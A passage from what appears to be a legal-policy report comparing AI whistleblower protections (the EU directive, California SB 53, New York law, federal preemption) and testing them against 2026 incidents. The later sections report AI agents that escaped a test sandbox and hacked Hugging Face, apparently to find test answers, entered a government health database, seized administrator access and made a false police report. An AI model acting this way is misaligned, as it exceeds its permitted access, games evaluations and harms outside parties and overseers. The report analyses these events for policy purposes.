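The directive protects workers, contractors, shareholders and people who have left, as long as they learned of the breach through their work. It also covers relatives who could suffer retaliation in their own jobs, which LawAI contrasts with SB 53. A whistleblower needs reasonable grounds to believe that her information is true. Unlike in California, she doesn't first have to show that her report contributed to the harm she suffered. Once she shows that she made a report and then suffered harm, the employer has to prove that the harm had another justification.

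#### The AI Office's reporting tool

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees general-purpose models, opened an online tool for whistleblowers on 24 November 2025. People can use it anonymously, in any official EU language, and receive follow-up questions through a secure inbox. For the tool's first eight months, someone who reported only a breach of the AI Act could not count on the directive's protection.

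An engineer in San Francisco can also send a report through the tool. But if her employer fired her for it, she probably could not use a European country's employment law to get her job back. Section 1107.1 would not clearly help her either, because the AI Office is not among the recipients it covers.

#### When an employee can go public

The directive protects some disclosures to the press, which neither SB 53 nor the federal bill does. An employee can go public if she has reported to the authorities and they have taken no appropriate action within three months, or six in justified cases. She can do so immediately if she has reasonable grounds to believe that:

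- the breach may pose an imminent or obvious danger to the public interest
- reporting to the authorities would expose her to retaliation
- the authorities are unlikely to deal with the breach effectively, for example because someone might destroy the evidence

Of these laws, the directive comes closest to the fourth principle of the Right to Warn letter, and it adds a deadline, which the letter lacked. If the engineer worked in Dublin and reported the model on 1 March, she could normally go to a newspaper after 1 June unless her report had led to appropriate action. What counts as appropriate is still open to argument, and she would have to be confident that she was reporting a breach of the AI Act, not just a danger.

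### The four laws compared

| Law | Persons | Subject matter | Recipients | Remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, Section 1107.1 | Employees who deal with the risk of critical safety incidents | Catastrophic dangers and violations of SB 53 | Attorney General, federal authorities, superiors and some covered colleagues | Injunction and attorney's fees; damages uncertain |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (not enacted) | Current and former employees and contractors | Failures to address danger, security lapses and violations of federal law | Agencies, Congress, superiors and colleagues who can act | Reinstatement, double back pay and damages |
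| New York Labor Law, Section 740 | Current and former employees and contractors | Dangers to public health or safety and violations of any law | Supervisors and public bodies, usually after telling the employer | Reinstatement, lost pay, punitive damages in some cases and a penalty of up to $10,000 |
| EU directive, as applied by the AI Act | Workers, former workers, contractors, shareholders and some relatives | Breaches of the AI Act | The company, national authorities, the AI Office and sometimes the public | Interim relief and full compensation under national law |

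All of these except SB 53 cover contractors, and New York has done so for five years. This makes California's exclusion harder to justify, though it doesn't prove that the drawbacks the Working Group warned about are small.

### What federal preemption would do to Section 1107.1

Preemption is the rule that a valid federal law overrides state law that conflicts with it, or that Congress intended to displace. SB 53 states that it does not apply to the extent that federal law preempts it, which adds little because the Constitution would produce the same result. SB 53 is also severable, meaning that if a court strikes down one part, the rest survives. A court could therefore strike down the duties to publish frameworks and leave Section 1107.1 in force, or the reverse.

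#### The executive order

President Trump's Executive Order 14365, issued in December 2025, directs federal officials to challenge state AI laws they consider excessive. It sets up a litigation task force and ties some federal funding to states' AI laws, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*. The privacy group EPIC contends that no president or agency can erase a state AI law (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). EPIC is right that an executive order can't repeal a state statute by itself, but the government could still persuade a court to strike one down. Cooley advised companies in March 2026 that the California and New York laws remain in force until Congress or the courts act.

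The Future of Privacy Forum thinks New York's RAISE Act may be more likely than SB 53 to survive a claim that it burdens interstate commerce, because the RAISE Act is limited to models developed, deployed or operating in New York, while SB 53 has no territorial limit. Section 1107.1 is probably harder to challenge on this ground than the rest of SB 53, because it regulates how companies treat employees whose contracts come under California law, and states have long regulated employment.

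#### A federal statute

Congress could weaken California's protections much more. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that would preempt state laws related to AI development for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). California could argue that Section 1107.1 is an employment law and so is not preempted. A company would reply that the section applies only to AI developers and mainly protects reports about the risks of AI. The company might well win, unless Congress made an exception for whistleblower laws.

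Section 1102.5 would almost certainly survive preemption, because it applies to every industry. But it protects reports of violations, and preemption could remove many of the rules that AI companies might violate. If SB 53's framework rules no longer applied, a company that skipped a promised safety test would be breaking only its own promise, as it was before 2026. Losing those rules could matter more than losing Section 1107.1, since they give every employee something to report, not just safety staff.

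New York's employees would fare better. Section 740 itself covers dangers and is not specific to AI, so a federal law aimed at state AI rules should not affect it. A state that wants its protection to outlast the federal debate has a good reason to put it in a general employment statute.

Federal protections could make up for what employees would lose if Congress preempted state law. Grassley's bill contains no clause displacing state law, so an employee could normally use both. Other proposals may offer whistleblower protections in exchange for preemption. Sayidali and colleagues report that the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft, has its own whistleblower protections, though they consider Grassley's stronger. If Congress passed preemption together with something like Grassley's text, most employees would be better off than they are under SB 53. If it passed preemption alone, safety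 staff would lose their protection for reporting dangers that break no law.

The outcome is hard to predict. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects that the midterms could bring a federal standard but will not end the patchwork of state laws. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026) notes that any bill must also survive a veto from a president who prefers light regulation. Whistleblower protection has support in both parties, so it could plausibly be part of a compromise. Preemption of state laws could plausibly be part of one too.

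The timing of federal preemption could affect an employee's pending claim. Suppose a company fires an evaluator in March 2027 for a report that Section 1107.1 protects, and Congress preempts the section that September, before her trial. If Congress did not say whether preemption applied to existing claims, she might have to argue that question before a court considered why the company fired her.

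## Checking whether the protections work in practice

Section 1107.1 has been in force for eleven months, long enough to look for signs that it works. One sign would be a trickle of reports from safety staff, followed by some response from the state or the companies. Less retaliation would be another, though nobody has a reliable count of how often it happened before. The best evidence would be a danger that a company fixed because an employee spoke up early, but companies have little reason to announce such fixes.

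As of December 2026, there is almost no public evidence of any of these. Assessing the law therefore means relying on company policies, interviews with employees and a series of incidents at OpenAI.

### Lawsuits, official action and new bills

No publicly reported lawsuit appears to rely on Section 1107.1. The closest is one that Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, filed in a California court in June 2026, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). Kim says he pushed for safety measures on the company's chatbot, Grok, and that his supervisor, xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba, rejected them. He says Ba fired him in September 2025, just before he was due to present to the company's leaders on AI safety. xAI did not immediately respond to requests for comment.

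Kim lost his job more than three months before Section 1107.1 took effect, so he is suing for retaliation and wrongful discharge under other California law. He alleges that neglecting safety "virtually guaranteed that the Company would commit unlawful acts", from discrimination to spreading weapons of mass destruction. His lawyers had good reason to present a safety concern as a warning about illegal acts, because older California law mostly protects reports of violations. Someone fired for raising the same concerns in 2026 might be able to rely on the danger itself, if it was specific and catastrophic enough.

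The state has no official count of reports yet, because the Attorney General's first annual summary is not due until 2027. That summary may be very short, since California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* requires the Attorney General to leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity or an employee's confidentiality. The Office of Emergency Services will start publishing its own summaries of critical safety incidents at about the same time, according to the National Law Review. The two would be more useful together. For example, comparing them could show whether employees used the hotline to report incidents that the state would not have learned about from companies.

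Attorney General Rob Bonta plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists" to help enforce the state's new AI laws, according to *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* (Cease, Weaver and colleagues, 2025). Such staff could matter for a report like the engineer's, which is only useful if somebody in the office understands her test results.

In 2026 the legislature passed dozens of AI and privacy bills but doesn't appear to have amended Section 1107.1, which protects AI safety staff from retaliation. One of those bills, SB 947, limits how employers use software to discipline or dismiss people. It also bans retaliation against employees who use their rights under it (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*, 2026). Two others set up a state framework for independent AI audits (WilmerHale, *California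 Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation*, 2026). If outside auditors examine more frontier models as a result, more of the people who discover dangers will be contractors, whom Section 1107.1 excludes.

### Why the silence is hard to interpret

A lack of lawsuits could mean that companies are complying. Their lawyers may have read the clause on injunctions and told managers not to retaliate against safety staff, which would be a success for the law. But it could also mean that employees are too afraid to report anything, and so companies have nobody to retaliate against.

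There are also more ordinary explanations. The law covers only some of the staff at a few companies, so it would probably produce few cases in its first year even if companies often broke it. Some disputes may be in private arbitration or may have ended in confidential settlements.

Companies could help outsiders tell these apart by publishing how many reports their internal channels receive. If a developer with 200 safety staff received 40 reports in a year and changed something in response to 15, that would suggest its employees trust the channel. If it received none, its staff probably don't know about the channel or don't trust it. SB 53 in effect requires a company to give figures like these to its directors, but not to the public.

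### What companies have published about their channels

SB 53 doesn't require a company to publish the rules of its internal reporting channel, so outsiders depend on what companies choose to reveal. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that assesses AI companies' safety practices, asked several of them whether they had a whistleblowing policy and whether it was public. OpenAI pointed to its "Raising Concerns Policy", a version of which it had published in October 2024. Anthropic and xAI said they had policies but kept them private.

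The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) has campaigned for companies to publish both their whistleblowing policies and evidence that they work. Its campaign page lists Google DeepMind and Meta among the companies that had published nothing, and describes OpenAI as an exception. The Information reports that OpenAI has introduced a new whistleblower policy since SB 53 passed, following similar steps by Anthropic. According to the same story, both have also lobbied against legislation that included protection for whistleblowers, on the grounds that it might put trade secrets at risk. Anthropic's lobbying is somewhat at odds with its praise for the protections in SB 53, though a company can support one bill and oppose others.

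OpenAI's earlier policy is the easiest to judge. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* found that it was general and offered few specific guarantees, and criticised OpenAI for running its reporting channels through its legal team, which would also defend the company against a complaint. That arrangement might still count as a "reasonable internal process" under SB 53. But OpenAI wrote the policy almost a year before the law existed, so the company can't have designed it to meet the law's requirements for monthly updates and quarterly reports to directors.

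The policy falls further short of the Right to Warn letter. OpenAI has met much of the letter's first principle by dropping its non-disparagement terms. Under the second principle, employees should be able to report concerns anonymously to the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation, so reporting to a company's own lawyers does not meet it. None of the five companies, including OpenAI, is known to have accepted the fourth principle, which protects employees who go public after other processes have failed.

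No such comparison is possible with Anthropic's and xAI's answers. Each company may have a channel that meets every requirement in SB 53, but outsiders had no way to check. Even less is public for Google DeepMind and Meta.

Some company policies may cover more kinds of concerns than the law does. In an earlier survey by the Future of Life Institute, from July 2025, at least one company answered that its policy covered credible safety concerns that "may not violate specific policies", including loss of control. An engineer there could use the company's channel to report a model that might kill 40 people, a number below SB 53's threshold. But the policy is only the company's promise, so she might have no claim if it fired her for reporting.

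### What employees say about them

A good whistleblowing policy does little for employees who don't know much about it. One insider quoted in *Call on AI Companies*, an appeal for companies to publish their policies, said, "I'm not well-informed about our company's whistleblowing procedures", and felt uncomfortable asking about them. Another expected that using the official channel would lead to subtle consequences rather than dismissal.

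The second problem would be difficult to address under SB 53, because an employee whose manager stops inviting her to important meetings will find it much harder to prove retaliation than one who loses her job. The appeal says that "many" employees don't know, understand or trust their companies' systems, but it gives no figures. The interviews therefore show that the problem exists, but not how common it is.

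It does give one figure from another field. Three-quarters of the people who received SEC whistleblower awards had first tried to deal with the problem inside their organisations. The appeal predicts that AI employees will behave the same way, which is plausible. But the figure leaves out people whose companies fixed the problem and people who gave up, so it is better as an argument for good internal channels than as a measure of how often they fail.

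Better numbers may come from a survey that AIWI opened to staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Microsoft AI. The survey is anonymous, and AIWI relies on how it recruits respondents to check that they work at these companies. It doesn't rank employers, which removes one reason to exaggerate. However, people with a grievance may be more likely to take part. AIWI has promised a report, but no numerical results are known.

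### OpenAI's agents as a test of the law

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, with the filters that normally block cyberattacks switched off. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that the models escaped the closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to look for the test answers. Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing.

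The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that in the preceding weeks OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had left the test environment and were misusing other people's resources. Suppose an OpenAI safety engineer noticed these signs in June, reported them to the Attorney General and lost her job.

She could argue that she had reported a catastrophic danger. SB 53 covers cyberattacks that a model carries out without human oversight, but she would also need reasonable cause to think the harm could reach the law's threshold. The attack is not known to have injured anyone. Agents that can break into one company might break into a hospital next, but a court could call that speculation.

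LawAI points out that SB 53 also doesn't protect someone for warning of the risk of a critical safety incident, even internally. To be protected, an engineer who said only that the test environment looked easy to escape would have to show that it created a catastrophic risk. Yet that warning would have been the most useful, because OpenAI could have acted on it before anything escaped.

She would have a better chance under Section 1102.5 if she reported a violation of law instead. California alleges in its lawsuit that OpenAI's testing and misleading safety claims broke the state's Unfair Competition Law and created a public nuisance. It would be hard to call an employee unreasonable for believing the same thing as the Attorney General. But the state didn't sue until November. In June, the engineer would have had to work this out for herself, and few engineers know much about unfair competition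 law.

The company's published framework might also have helped her. According to the complaint, OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies, but SB 53 makes it illegal to break only the published framework. This protection is becoming less useful as companies promise less. KQED cites a Future of Life Institute assessment that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if models approached certain dangers.

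Finally, the engineer might have reported that OpenAI had failed to tell the state about an incident. KQED says the law did not require OpenAI to do so, because it covers only incidents that injure people or cause catastrophic harm and expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. That slightly overstates the law's limits. Deception by a model can count without any injury, and the exclusion applies only to tests designed to provoke deception, while OpenAI was testing hacking. Her claim would still have been uncertain, since a state official later said the attack fell below the reporting threshold.

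The same routes give different results for other incidents in 2026. In each case, the employee reports to the Attorney General before the public finds out.

| Incident | Safety employee reports a catastrophic danger | Any employee reports a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Agents misuse outsiders' resources before the Hugging Face attack | Arguable | Fairly strong |
| Agents enter an Australian government health database | Doubtful | Fairly strong |
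| Agents gain administrator access to critical OpenAI systems | Arguable | Depends on the framework and whether the agents deceived OpenAI |
| A model escapes its test environment and posts on GitHub, a site for sharing code | Doubtful | Depends on the framework |

An employee's report would matter most in the third incident. Hugging Face noticed the break-in to its computers, but no outsider could have noticed agents taking over OpenAI's own. It is also unclear whether the law would protect the employee, who would have to argue either that losing control of these systems could lead to mass casualties or that OpenAI had broken a specific promise or reporting duty.

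### Whether employees helped the state's lawsuit

The complaint's introduction doesn't mention a confidential report from an employee. It attributes the figure of more than 80 losses of control to what OpenAI "recently admitted" to the Attorney General's office. It also quotes current and former OpenAI employees on the risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control", but as a general warning about the technology rather than as evidence of what happened in July.

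An employee could still have helped secretly, since the state would have good reason to hide a source. But according to the complaint, OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. If the state had a well-placed informant, it would probably know more about those incidents, though it might not admit it.

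In August 2026, 15 states also demanded answers from OpenAI about the attack, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). Four advocacy groups filed a separate lawsuit against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites news stories for several incidents, including a false report that an Anthropic model made to the Philadelphia police. As far as the public record shows, the people investigating these companies learned about the incidents from the companies, the victims and the press, not from whistleblowers using the new law.

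The lawsuit makes it safer for employees to come forward, because it gives them good grounds to believe they are reporting violations. It doesn't help METR, the research group that investigated the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI's request, because SB 53 doesn't protect outside evaluators.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was METR's technical contact. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information. It told Forlini (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026) that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and did not link the dismissals to METR or the attack.

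Korbak, Wang and Balesni dispute this. Korbak said OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Wang said the company's reason was that she had opened an executive's email. Their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, says she had been given access for recruiting, had asked IT to remove it, and reported the mistake within minutes. The three also deny leaking a story about one of OpenAI's models to The Information. OpenAI has not published its evidence, so outsiders can't tell who is right.

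Korbak and Balesni would probably count as covered employees on any reading of SB 53, yet the law may do little to protect them. METR is a private organisation, so Section 1107.1 doesn't protect disclosures to it. If OpenAI fired Korbak only for what he told METR, he would probably have no claim under that section, even if he had described a catastrophic danger. Balesni says he discussed his work with executives and board members. That might help him if he told someone with authority over him about a specific danger, but the letter doesn't say that he did. It describes the three doing their jobs and doesn't invoke any whistleblower law.

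The Right to Warn letter asked for a way for employees to raise concerns with an independent organisation with relevant expertise, such as METR. SB 53 has no equivalent, and an employee who works with outside evaluators every day may not realise that the law doesn't protect what she tells them.

The dismissals may discourage other employees from speaking up, whatever the reason for them. The three write that their former colleagues are now afraid to speak, and ask OpenAI to state clearly how staff may work with outside safety groups. A judge deciding on an injunction under Section 1107.1 would have to consider this kind of chilling effect, but only if one of the three sued under it.

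*OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) presents the dismissals as evidence that AI companies alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. That claim is a little too strong, since Hugging Face disclosed the July attack before OpenAI did. It is closer to the truth for incidents that never leave a company's own computers.

### Employees who go to the press

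Some employees do talk, but often to journalists. AIWI counted sixteen cases between March 2025 and February 2026 of insiders anonymously raising AI safety concerns through the press. In October 2026, Semafor published *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026), a story based on internal OpenAI messages. On 24 November, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies had found such models hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop.

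The Axios story gives no figure for "many" employees, but others are worried too. Korbak and colleagues mention a petition called Pacing the Frontier that 394 OpenAI employees signed. A lack of concern therefore probably doesn't explain why there are no known reports under Section 1107.1.

SB 53 covers dangers from models that a company uses only internally. A member of the safety staff could therefore have told the Attorney General much of what employees told Axios, and the law would have protected her if she described a specific danger. The employees who spoke to the press have only their anonymity to protect them.

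Safety staff may have gone to the press because they expected faster results than from the hotline. But outsiders can count only the disclosures that appear in the press. Staff could have made just as many reports to the Attorney General, and nobody outside the office would know until 2027.
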